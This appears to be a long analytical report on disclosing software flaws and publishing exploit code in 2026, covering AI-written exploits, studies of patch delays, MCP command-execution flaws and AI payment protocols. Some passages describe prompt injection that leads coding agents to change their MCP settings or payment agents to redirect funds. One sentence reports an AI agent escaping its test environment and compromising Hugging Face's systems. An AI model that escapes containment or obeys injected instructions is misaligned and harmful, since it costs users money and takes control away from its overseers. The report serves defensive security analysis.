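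Attackers also moved quickly in other cases in 2026. In late August, they were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers before the flaws became public. Within a day of disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used AI models to build their own working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign tracked by GreyNoise hit hundreds of organisations, probably also using exploits built with AI. The attackers gained full administrative control of one network within minutes.

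AI does not make every attacker competent. On 21 October vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. Otto reports that they were probably AI-generated. The people who posted them either had not tested them or could not tell that they had failed. More capable groups do test their exploits. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the North Korean group APT45 had sent AI models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check that exploits worked.

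These examples come from companies that sell security services, which are more likely to publicise fast attacks than slow ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds more broadly that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Project Zero went further in November 2026 and based its new deadlines on the assumption that there is no delay between a patch and an exploit. That assumption is prudent for setting policy, but Flowise shows that it does not hold for every flaw.

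### Which attackers still need published exploit code

Withholding exploit code does not hinder a system like exploit_agent, which starts from the patch. It also does not affect attackers who knew of the flaw before the vendor did, because the finder's decision comes too late. Google counted 22 such flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, though a single month could be an outlier.

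As with OpenClaw, withholding exploit code still slows attackers who can't produce a working exploit themselves, even with an AI model's help. The failed PHP exploits suggest there are many such attackers. A demonstration from the person who found the flaw is valuable to them because it works, unlike the hundreds of fakes. Without it, they must wait for somebody else to publish a working exploit or learn to test their own. It is hard to say how long this takes, and AI models are likely to shorten it.

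How much withholding exploit code slows attackers also depends on the type of flaw. Someone who understood the Langflow flaw had little left to work out, so withholding the code might have delayed a capable attacker by a few hours. The attack on Cline had several stages, so an AI model given only a vague notice would have had much more to reconstruct, and each step could have failed.

A delay of a day or two also helps only users who act during it. According to Sysdig, organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, so most would have been just as exposed after such a delay as before it. But restricting access to a server is quicker than testing and installing a new version, and an administrator who receives a clear warning can do it in an afternoon.

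### How much an advisory has to reveal

Three official texts described the Langflow flaw at different levels of detail. *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* (thrunt, 2026) reproduces the third, CISA's entry.

| Text | What an attacker learns | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory, 16 and 17 March | Location, cause, conditions and a working exploit | Block the faulty part, and test whether a new version is safe |
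| CVE record, 20 March | Location and cause | Block the faulty part |
| CISA's description, 25 March | That the flaw involves public workflows | Switch off public workflows, or stop using Langflow |

The CVE record omits the exploit, which would have been of little practical use to an administrator. A skilled attacker could still have learned nearly everything from the record, because it identifies the faulty part and explains why the code runs.

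CISA's one-sentence description discloses the least, but it is also a poor warning. CISA wrote that the flaw "could allow building public flows without requiring authentication", which Langflow's developers intended to be possible. An administrator who knew the product might have concluded that nothing was wrong, and would not have learned from the description that strangers could run commands on the server.

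A short notice could have done better than all three by describing the consequence and the precautions without revealing where the flaw is. It might have said that anyone able to reach a Langflow server could run commands on it without a password, that no released version was safe, and that administrators should put the server behind a login and replace any keys stored on it.

A vaguer notice makes the flaw harder for attackers to find, but it also makes it harder for users to block only the faulty part. Sysdig could advise users to do that because it named the part. Without the name, a company would have to put the whole server behind a login, which would shut out the visitors its public chatbot serves. Some companies would accept that for a few days, and others would ignore the warning.

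A vague notice would have delayed attacks on Langflow only briefly. The fix had been in the public code since 10 March, and any notice of a critical flaw would have led attackers to look at recent changes. Researchers needed less than a day to develop an exploit for PaperCut, which suggests that a capable attacker might have had one for Langflow by the following evening.

The maintainers could have gained much more by changing the order of events. On 10 March they had a fix and no record of an attack. They could have put the fix into a release, tested that release against Srivastava's demonstration, and published it with a short advisory on the same day. Srivastava could have published the exploit some weeks later. Until then he could have shared it privately with researchers like those at JFrog, so that they could check the fix without the exploit being available to everyone scanning the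 internet.

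## Studies of whether published exploit code helps attackers or defenders

The case for holding back exploit code for some weeks after a fix, as Srivastava could have done with Langflow, rests on three premises:

1. Many users remain unpatched for a while after a fix comes out.
2. Published exploit code makes attacks materially cheaper, or brings them sooner.
3. Defenders can protect themselves without the code.

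Security researchers dispute all three, and some have tried to test them with data. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, offer a simple model of how patching and exploit code affect an attacker's choice. Suppose an attacker launches k attacks on machines picked at random. A share n of all machines has the flaw to begin with, and users have patched a share θ of those, so each attack succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). If each success is worth ρ to the attacker, the attacks pay when

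ρkn(1 − θ) > C₀ + ck

where C₀ is the one-off cost of writing or obtaining an exploit and c is the cost of each attempt. As users patch, θ rises and the attacker has less to gain. Publishing exploit code lowers C₀. A finder who waits is trying to keep C₀ high until θ has had time to rise. C₀ is highest for attackers who can't write their own exploits. How large these effects are is a question for data.

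### Publishing before a fix exists

Supporters of full disclosure have long argued that publication forces vendors to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested this on flaws recorded by CERT/CC and SecurityFocus in the early 2000s. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also moved faster on flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. This is firmer evidence than the Month of AI Bugs could provide, but it concerns telling the public that a flaw exists, not publishing code that exploits it. Once a vendor has released a patch, there is little more that public pressure can make it do, so the finding supports disclosure deadlines much more than it supports releasing exploit code.

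Releasing exploit code before the patch seems to help attackers. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that Kenna paid for the analysis, combined patching records for nearly 500 organisations with attack reports from the security company Fortinet and others. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch. In the previous volume, the difference was 47 days. The difference grows with the length of time examined, so neither number is a constant.

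Cyentia also looked for benefits that might make up for the earlier attacks, such as whether releasing exploit code before a patch led administrators to fix flaws sooner. They took an average of 63 days to fix those flaws, compared with 53 when the patch came first. However, Cyentia counted the days from the CVE's publication, so part of the extra ten days may be time spent waiting for the vendor's patch. The comparison therefore does not show how administrators respond to exploit code once they have a patch to install.

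Kenna Security's claim that it "ruled out all other hypotheses" for the 98-day shift is too strong, because it tested only three. Another possibility is that researchers sometimes publish code early because attackers are already using the flaw, in which case the attacks would have caused the early publication.

### How long users stay unpatched

The premise that many users remain unpatched is the best supported of the three. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* followed 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers later exploited. Organisations generally took a month after a patch was released to fix half of their vulnerable machines. Attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of the organisations they would eventually target. If exploit code were withheld for 30 days, many users would therefore patch before most of the attacks came, though security sensors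 recorded a first attack within 30 days for about half of the flaws.

The strongest objection to delaying publication of an exploit is that the delay doesn't help people who don't patch during it. Patching speeds vary widely between products. In Kenna's later data, organisations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took around 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP software. Waiting 30 days to publish an exploit therefore probably protects most affected organisations if the flaw is in Microsoft software, but few if it is in SAP's, and a finder can hardly wait two and a half years. How long it is sensible to wait depends on how the product updates itself.

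These figures come from organisations that pay for software that tracks their vulnerabilities. People who run an agent at home are probably slower to update, unless the agent updates automatically. For installations that nobody updates, which seem to be common with OpenClaw, withholding exploit code only postpones the risk.

### Attacks on flaws with public exploit code

Published exploit code appears at first sight to bring many more attacks. Kenna Security reports that, among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that allow remote code execution, the ratio was nearly 30.

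Kenna's overall shares also make it possible to work out how often attackers exploited flaws with and without public code.

| | Share of all flaws | Share of the group that attackers exploited | Share of all exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 6.5% | 20% | 35% |
| No known public exploit code | 93.5% | 2.6% | 65% |

A flaw with public code was nearly eight times as likely to come under attack, but attackers exploited about two thirds of the flaws they used without any known public code. Both findings are consistent with skilled attackers writing their own exploits and using them sparingly, while a much larger group reuses public code. The 15-fold difference implies that flaws with public code drew roughly nine tenths of attack activity, although they were only a third of the exploited flaws.

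*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) found a similar pattern in earlier attacks, using data that Symantec's antivirus products had collected from 11 million Windows computers. Bilge and Dumitras checked whether files that Symantec had linked to known flaws had appeared on any of these computers before the flaws became public. They identified 18 zero-days, flaws that attackers were exploiting before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose, by a factor of about 100,000 in the most extreme case. Among exploits found in the data for flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, 42% appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

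The increase shows how much more dangerous a flaw can become once it is no longer secret, but it cannot be attributed to code published by researchers. Working exploits for all 18 flaws were already circulating, and Bilge and Dumitras think the growth most likely came from other criminals copying them. Bilge and Dumitras counted variants of malicious files, so some of the increase may also be the same exploit repackaged many times.

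The security company Trustwave set up decoy servers in six countries to imitate five business products, and collected traffic from more than 38,000 internet addresses. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that networks of hijacked computers began sending attacks days to weeks after a proof of concept appeared. This timing is consistent with attackers copying the code, though they could also have been working from the patch.

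The main objection to the premise that published exploit code matters is that attackers can develop exploits from patches. Mador, a researcher at Trustwave, told SC Media that even without a public proof of concept, attackers "can still reverse engineer the patches" and sell the resulting exploits on underground forums. The study by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang offers early evidence of this. When a flaw became public together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. They concluded that attackers had learned something from the patches that they had not learned from the announcements. Sysdig's 20-hour figure for Langflow doesn't clearly support the objection, because the Langflow advisory contained a working exploit.

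### Why the correlation misleads

Even if publishing exploit code had no effect, flaws with public code would attract more attacks, because researchers and attackers both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, give them control of the machine, and affect a product with many users. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public proofs of concept for 43.8% of code injection flaws, the type that affected Langflow, but for only 10.3% of flaws that let a program read memory outside its intended area. The types with the most public code tended to be easy to exploit, have serious consequences, and have already been studied extensively.

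Causation can also run in reverse, because attacks on a flaw give researchers a good reason to write a proof of concept and sometimes a method to copy. Measurement adds a further bias. Security sensors recognise attacks by their known features, so attacks that use an unchanged public exploit are much easier to count than those that use a private one. Kenna compared only remote code execution flaws, which removes some of the differences between flaws but does not solve either problem.

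A better method is to compare each flaw with itself over time, which controls for whatever made it attractive to attackers from the start. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang did this with 14 decoy computers, observed during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random and counted attacks on each when it was secret, when it was public but had no patch, and when it was patched. They calculated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day.

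That number appears to contain a mistake. The average for published flaws falls from 2.24 attacks a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation treats the fall as a rise. With the sign corrected, the average effect of publication drops to about 0.25. The paper's separate statistical model, which also compares each flaw with itself, gives an increase of 0.11. Publication still seems to have increased attacks, but the effect was small and uncertain, and attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws.

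The same study is the only one here that tried to isolate the effect of exploit code while allowing for differences between flaws. It found no significant effect, but this is very weak evidence because the model already had a separate term for nearly every flaw that was attacked. By the researchers' own account, that left only one flaw from which to estimate the effect of exploit code. They also counted a written explanation of how to exploit a flaw as exploit code, although a finder has to distinguish between the two.

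None of these studies compares releasing code on the day of the patch with releasing it a month later, which is the choice most finders face. Project Zero's move to 90+30 in 2021 created an opportunity to make that comparison. Kenna Security praised the extra 30 days, but the data ended in 2020, so it inferred their value from how slowly organisations patch. Public code probably increases attacks by people who could not have written it. The true effect is probably well below a factor of 15, though it is unknown how far below.

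### What defenders do with exploit code

Defenders use exploit code for several purposes, and the assumption that they can manage without it is weaker for some purposes than others.

The simplest defensive use of exploit code is to check whether a fix works, as JFrog did with Langflow 1.8.2. A company can also run the code against its own servers to see whether an extra precaution, such as a firewall rule, blocks the attack. Neither use requires the code to be public on the first day if the finder will share it privately with people who can test the fix.

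Detection is harder to arrange in private because many companies write their own rules for spotting attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents Encore, a tool that turns a public proof of concept into rules for searching a company's logs. Of the 45 flaws in its evaluation, 37 had a published rule for this kind of log. For 33 of those, exploit code written in Python had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared, so a defender with such a tool might have had protection about three weeks sooner. Mador told SC Media that restricting access to exploit code may hold back accurate detection "while the bad guys can still develop and use them".

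This is the strongest argument for early release, but it has limits. Around 40% of the proofs of concept in the study's collection left no trace in the process, file or network logs that companies typically keep. Detection rules also help only organisations that have someone to run them, which excludes most people with an agent on a home computer. Cyentia found that antivirus and network signatures arrived sooner when the patch came before the exploit code, perhaps because coordinated disclosure gives security companies time to prepare. The Zero Day Initiative protects Trend Micro's customers early without giving attackers the code, but this early protection doesn't cover anyone else.

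Cyentia also examined whether faster signatures would have caught many more attacks. For 17% of flaws, the first known attack came on the day a signature went into use, which suggests that earlier attacks had gone unnoticed. But those first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of all attacks recorded over two years. Because most attacks come long after a signature exists, one that arrives two or three weeks late would still catch the majority. It could miss the early attacks, which are more likely to come from skilled groups with specific targets.

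Companies also use public exploit code to decide which flaws to fix first. Only 3.7% of flaws in Kenna's data were known to be under attack, so an administrator who treated every advisory as urgent would waste most of the effort. The eightfold difference suggests that the existence of public code is a useful sign of danger, but publishing code to provide that sign would create some of the danger. A finder can instead state that a working exploit exists, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC could confirm it.

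Finally, public code lets outsiders check whether a finder is telling the truth. Many finders work for companies that sell security products and gain from alarming claims, and AI has made false reports easy to produce. The maintainers of cURL, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 after a flood of AI-generated ones. The share of valid reports had dropped from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025 (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*). A working demonstration is enough to show a maintainer that a flaw is real, and the finder can send it privately. Customers and other researchers need the code to be public to judge for themselves, but they can usually wait a month for it.

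### Newer data and AI-written exploits

The older studies cover conventional software and date from before attackers could ask an AI model to write an exploit. Most of the flaws they examined were in products such as Windows, Adobe Reader and web servers. None of the studies covers agent platforms or prompt injection, where the exploit may be a paragraph of ordinary English.

These studies also come from a time when writing an exploit usually took a specialist. Even then, public exploit code often appeared quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws over six years. The median time to publication was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because a minority of exploits appeared much later. One finder's decision to wait therefore matters only if nobody else publishes an exploit in the meantime.

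A newer paper, *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, reports a somewhat longer delay before exploit code is published for the most serious flaws. Among high- and critical-severity flaws that CISA lists as exploited and that have a public proof of concept, the code had appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure, as of September 2025. This median covers a different set of flaws from the earlier one, so the difference does not show that publication has slowed down.

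Attackers often move faster than that. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), a study of how well public records document exploitation, cites an analysis by Charrier and Weiner of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers exploited, either as zero-days or after disclosure. The average time to exploitation was five days. Attackers used 97 of the flaws (70%) as zero-days, so no decision about publishing exploit code could have prevented the first attacks on them. Such a decision could still have affected how far the attacks spread, as the Symantec data suggest.

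By 2026, AI models could write many exploits themselves. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April, reads a program's code, tests guesses about where it might fail, and returns a report with a working exploit. On ExploitBench, a US government test that measures how many attack goals a model achieves with exploits it develops, Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time scored 38.1 and 40.7. In the attacker's choice described above, these models reduce C₀ for anyone who can get them to write exploits, whether or not a finder publishes. The public versions restrict the riskiest uses, so published code still saves effort for an attacker who can't get around the restrictions.

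AI is helping to find more software flaws, but it has not yet produced a matching rise in attacks on them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a group of large US companies for defensive work. Mosk compared the participants' published vulnerabilities with those of Chinese technology companies, which could not use the model. The participants more than doubled their disclosures. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the participants' flaws within a month of disclosure. Relative to the Chinese companies, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, while the number of exploited flaws did not change.

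Many more advisories did not bring more attacks. Defenders may have been finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered, which fits with most of the decline being in zero-days. Attackers may also have had more flaws than they could use. The result is encouraging for publishing advisories, but it does not isolate the effect of releasing exploit code. Anthropic chose the participants, Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, and the data cover only the first months after the launch. Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them, so the study can't show whether AI has shortened the patch gap.

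### Attack agents without a vendor to notify

The studies above concern programs that exploit one flaw. Researchers also publish attack agents, which are AI agents that look for weaknesses in a system and exploit them with little or no human help. Companies hire people to do this to their own systems, a practice called penetration testing. An attack agent can make the work much cheaper, both for these companies and for criminals.

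Happe and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure has no workable equivalent for an AI agent built to carry out attacks. An exploit for one flaw can stay private until users have a patch, but an attack agent has no particular target. Its developer gives an AI model tools and general instructions, which they compare to teaching students the methods of penetration testing. With no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for, there is no clear date when release becomes safe. This was less of a problem with older toolkits such as Metasploit, a selected collection of exploits, because whoever writes an exploit can withhold it until the corresponding patch is out.

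An author could try to recreate an embargo by running the agent on widely used software before release and reporting the vulnerabilities it finds. This would protect users of that software from some of the first attacks, but it would not cover untested software or mistakes in a particular company's network setup. The agent may also become more capable after release, even if its author changes nothing, because users can connect it to a newer model. Happe and Cito's own agent, cochise, reportedly succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with models released around November 2025, so an earlier safety review would have badly underestimated it.

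The same example weakens the case for withholding the agent's code. If most of the improvement comes from the model, an attacker who has the model can probably build an adequate agent around it, as the operators of exploit_agent did. How companies release their models then matters more than whether the agent's code is published. Happe and colleagues favour openly available models for defence in general, but recommend that developers of models with offensive abilities keep them on their own servers, verify customers' identities and monitor their use. They ask people who write attack agents to publish a safety review stating which actions the software should refuse and which it can't reliably prevent. Flaws that an agent finds should go through coordinated disclosure as usual.

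Restricted access also hinders defenders, who have little time to apply for special access in the middle of an incident. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment during an evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request, so the company used a model with downloadable weights instead.

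Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to an embargo for a general-purpose attack capability. Selected defenders got early access to the model, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. An ordinary embargo includes the vendor whose product has the flaw, but most vendors whose software the model could attack had no access at first, and companies in China and Russia could not get it at all. Independent researchers were also left out. Mosk estimates that those who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved to other vendors' products. That may have benefited users of those products, since more people were now searching them by older means.

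## MCP and agent payment protocols, 2026: flaws in shared designs and reports that vendors decline

In 2026 researchers also reported flaws in protocols, the shared rules that agents follow when they connect to tools or make payments. Langflow's maintainers could fix its code for everyone, but no single maintainer can repair all the products that many companies and volunteers build on the same protocol. Anthropic and Google, which created two of these protocols, both declined the reports they received. When a vendor plans no fix, the finder has to decide how long to keep quiet.

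### Keeping a secret among many vendors

A protocol usually consists of a written specification and one or more software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code that developers build into their own products. A weakness in either can end up in every product that uses it. If the finder tells only the protocol's owner, these developers learn of the flaw from the public announcement. Telling them all in advance avoids this, but one leak is enough to end the embargo. If each of 30 recipients independently has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that nobody leaks is about 74%. At 95% each, it is about 21%. Recipients also work at different speeds, so the first to release a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers while the slowest is still testing.

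Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) has far more than 30 implementers, but the coordination procedure on the project's security page covers only its official SDKs. Maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others share the flaw, then coordinate so that all the fixes and advisories come out together. The procedure does not extend to products built with the SDKs, and it leads to joint fixes only if the maintainers accept that there is something to fix.

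*“Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features”* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an earlier case in which researchers told several AI vendors about a flaw shared by their commercial language models. An attacker could exploit it by changing text in a way that readers could not see. The researchers received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix the flaw at the time.

### Command execution in MCP

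MCP gives an agent access to outside tools through small programs called MCP servers. Under the stdio option, the agent platform starts the server by running a command on its own machine, and the SDK runs whatever command it receives. This is reasonable as long as the machine's owner chooses the command, but the security company OX Security found many products in which someone else could choose it and gain remote code execution. The command ran even if it did not start a working MCP server, because the software checked for one only afterwards.

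OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, they assumed the fault was in a component from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. They then traced it to Anthropic's own MCP code and looked for the same weakness elsewhere.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways an outsider could supply the command. Some products had a settings page where anyone could add MCP servers without logging in. Others required a login, but Bisheng, for example, let anyone register. Upsonic and Flowise accepted only a short list of programs, but some of those programs could start others, so the restriction failed. DocsGPT and Letta did not show the stdio option on their settings pages, but their servers still accepted it. In coding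 tools, prompt injection could make the agent change its own MCP settings.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* probably overstates the danger. Automated systems download the same packages repeatedly, and many developers who use an SDK never give outsiders access to its settings. The 200,000 servers are an upper estimate. OX also counted more than 7,000 servers reachable by anyone over the internet, but an outsider who can reach a server can't necessarily supply a command to it. The stronger evidence is that OX ran commands on the live services of six companies. It also submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces for MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

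### Anthropic's answer and the case against it

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing tool, quotes Anthropic as replying that the behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that it considered the design "a secure default". LangChain answered that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, another MCP library, also said that stdio starts a program by design. Google's Gemini-CLI team called the problem a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

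ITPro quotes a different statement from Anthropic, that the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". This seems to concern coding tools, which ask the user before changing their MCP settings. It does not cover cases where a stranger supplies a command through a web page. OX objects that users may approve a change without understanding it, but the vendors of these tools do not count a flaw as a vulnerability if the user had to agree first. Windsurf was the only coding tool in OX's tests that changed the settings without asking, and the only one to receive a CVE.

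Anthropic's position is reasonable for the SDK. The purpose of stdio is to start a program, and only the product that accepts a command can check whether it came from the machine's owner or from somebody on the internet. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security page, a malicious server can run any code once the user has started it, so the SDK does not try to contain it. That argument applies only when the user chose the server, but in OX's most serious cases an outsider chose the command.

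Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, defends the design by comparing it with ordinary programming tools. A developer who copies a project from the internet and opens it in an editor may let half a dozen kinds of configuration file run commands, a risk developers have tolerated for years. The comparison works well for a coding agent on a developer's own machine, but less well for a server that accepts MCP settings from the public.

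OX's main argument, as its researchers told ITPro, is that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and correct the same weakness. The Flowise case supports this, because Flowise's developers had tried to filter the commands and OX still got past the filter.

OX asked Anthropic for four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- The SDK would start only servers described in advance in a manifest, a file that states what the program is and how to run it.
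- It would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode before using commands that can vary.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

Manifests would probably have prevented the most attacks, but they would also have broken products that let users add any server. Flowise's experience suggests that blocking certain programs would not have been enough. The dangerous mode would have taken little effort to add and made careless developers stop and think, but products with an open settings page would have needed to switch it on. A change to the protocol would have protected users only after each product adopted the new SDK and users of self-installed products then updated, although OX claimed it would have protected millions of users "instantly".

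Anthropic declined all four, but after OX's first report it changed its security policy to recommend caution with MCP adapters, particularly stdio ones. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal suggested a fix would be hard to make without breaking functionality. That seems likely, but so many independent teams made the same mistake that it is hard to call the design a "secure default". Most of the individual flaws were errors in the products themselves, but Anthropic could have made those errors less likely.

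### Which products changed

Because the protocol did not change, OX had to approach each product's developers separately. It made more than 30 private disclosures and published on 15 April, 98 days after contacting Anthropic. The table draws on OX's main post and its advisory, which OX appears to have updated since.

| Product | CVE | Response that OX recorded |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed |
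| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Fixed, with no version given |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed on its own website; OX's two accounts disagree about the self-installed version |
| Letta | None | Fixed on its own website; all self-installed versions listed as affected |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | No fix recorded |
| Langflow | None | No fix recorded |
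| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | One each | No fix recorded |

Letta protected customers of its hosted service first, and possibly only them. People who ran the open-source version themselves could read on 15 April that they were vulnerable, but OX listed no fixed version.

LiteLLM, which gives companies a single point of access to many AI models, responded more fully than most. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, point out that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, and that the fixed version also requires an administrator's role. The public record reproduced by the security company Intruder scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the assumption that an attacker needs no login, although OX had labelled it as requiring one.

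The CVE was also published late. OX announced the number in April, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) gives the publication date as 15 July, three months after the advisory.

Attackers targeted LiteLLM sooner than that. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting litellm package* (2026) covers another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which became public on 20 April, and marks it as attacked. A social media post reproduced by Intruder says that both flaws had the same cause and fix, and that in June CISA added the later one to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. OX's advisory might have pointed attackers to LiteLLM five days earlier, but the later flaw had its own public notice, so whether they used the advisory or the notice is unknown. In either case, a fixed version was available to users who knew they needed it.

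### What OX published

The advisory names 14 products and withholds the names of three more. It identifies the faulty file in several products and explains how OX got past the restrictions in others. It doesn't include a complete exploit, but the flaws are so simple that an attacker who knows where a product accepts a command has almost everything needed, as with Langflow's earlier flaw.

Withholding the three names probably gave those vendors some extra time, but the general weakness was public, so an attacker could still test any product that lets users add MCP servers. Customers of the three products could not tell that the warning applied to them. OX Security does not say why it withheld these names while publishing details of other products that had no fix.

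OX Security was right to name the unfixed products, because the people running them could act at once. It advised them to take such services off the public internet, run them in a sandbox and refuse MCP settings from outside. They could do all of this without knowing which file contains the fault, so OX could have warned Langflow's users that strangers might run commands on their servers, given them the same precautions, and sent the file names only to the maintainers. Developers of similar products would have had less help in checking their own code, but a general description of the mistake would have been enough for most of them.

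Keeping the general weakness secret for longer would probably have achieved little. Other researchers had reported at least five flaws with the same cause in 2025 and 2026, in products including Cursor and LibreChat, but each had treated the problem as a fault in one product. OX showed the connection between the flaws, which helped both attackers and defenders.

### A 90-day embargo on payment flaws

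The MCP flaws let outsiders run commands, but payment protocols carry a more direct risk because they let agents spend their users' money. *AIP-Bench* (Louck, 2026), published in July, presents a dataset of attacks on three such platforms: CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google designed AP2 so that an AI agent can shop for a person and prove that the person authorised the purchase. The accompanying study lists 33 flaws, 14 in AP2, 11 in CoralOS and 8 in uAgents.

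Most of these flaws do not depend on fooling an AI model. CoralOS, for example, gets payment addresses from another server without checking who owns the accounts. A malicious server can supply the attacker's address, and using a model that is harder to fool would not prevent this. CoralOS also accepts descriptions of other agents from a marketplace without checking that they are genuine. An attacker could use a fake description to deliver a prompt injection, but whether the injection works does depend on the model. In the study's tests, three of eight models almost always followed the injected instruction to change the payment address, while both Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

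The evidence is stronger for some flaws than for others. The study reports that every attempt against running software succeeded, but it tested only one of the AP2 findings this way and based the rest on reading the code. The demonstration of a hijacked payment showed that CoralOS would prepare a payment to the wrong account, which is a serious flaw, but the test stopped before any money moved.

The study notified all three organisations on 6 July and set a 90-day embargo ending on 4 October. Its public version appeared during the embargo and left out exact code locations and exploit code. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not yet answered by then. Google's reward programme for open-source software had declined the AP2 reports, citing two of its project tiers. Three advisories then went to GitHub separately.

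Google's refusal is harder to interpret than Anthropic's. A reward programme can decline to pay for a report because of the project's rank, even if the flaw is real. Google may also regard the AP2 code as unfinished, since it is a reference implementation, an example for developers to learn from. But developers copy reference code, and a real shop built from this example could lack the same security checks.

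Fixing the example would not solve everything. The study divides the 14 AP2 flaws by where they arise:

| Where the flaw arises | Number | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the Python example | 3 | Adding checks that the version in the Go language already makes |
| In both examples, or in code they share | 8 | Changes to both |
| In the specification | 3 | A change to the protocol's rules |

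A developer could write entirely new code that follows the specification exactly and still end up with the last three flaws. Only the specification's maintainers can correct them for everyone, as with the MCP SDKs. The embargo did not include the companies that had built on AP2, so they had no private warning of flaws they might need to fix themselves.

Other researchers were also examining AP2. At the DEF CON 34 security conference, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera presented five prompt injection attacks in *Poisoned Mandates*, all of which began with text in a product description. The attacks used different flaws but went through the same reference code, and anyone studying that code so closely could have noticed a missing login check.

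### Exploits withheld, attack steps published

The payment dataset revealed more than its labels suggest. By 30 July, it contained 16 attack scenarios, with the names of the affected files replaced by a notice that they would appear on 4 October. Other fields, including the attack scripts and result files, were also missing. But 11 of the 16 entries listed attack steps, and one description gave line numbers in the code, although the location field was blank.

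For the simpler flaws, such as a payment tool that doesn't check who is calling it, those steps would have been enough for a competent programmer to write an exploit. All three platforms have public source code, so an attacker who knows the name of a faulty function can find it with a text search. The missing scripts would have mattered more for attacks that require several stages or precise timing.

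Each entry also recommended a fix, which was useful to developers. A dataset that listed the type of flaw, its consequence and the fix, but left out the attack steps, would have served them nearly as well until October. Researchers who wanted to test defences with the dataset would have had to wait or ask Louck for private access.

It is unclear whether the full material appeared on 4 October as planned. CoralOS version 1.4.0 corrected one flaw, which let two simultaneous payments exceed a budget, but the vulnerable code behind the other ten findings remained. The study does not attribute that correction to its report. Without signs of further fixes, there is no evidence that the 90 days made these platforms safer, and releasing the exploits when that period ended would have left users exposed to anyone who downloaded the scripts.

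### How often vendors decline reports

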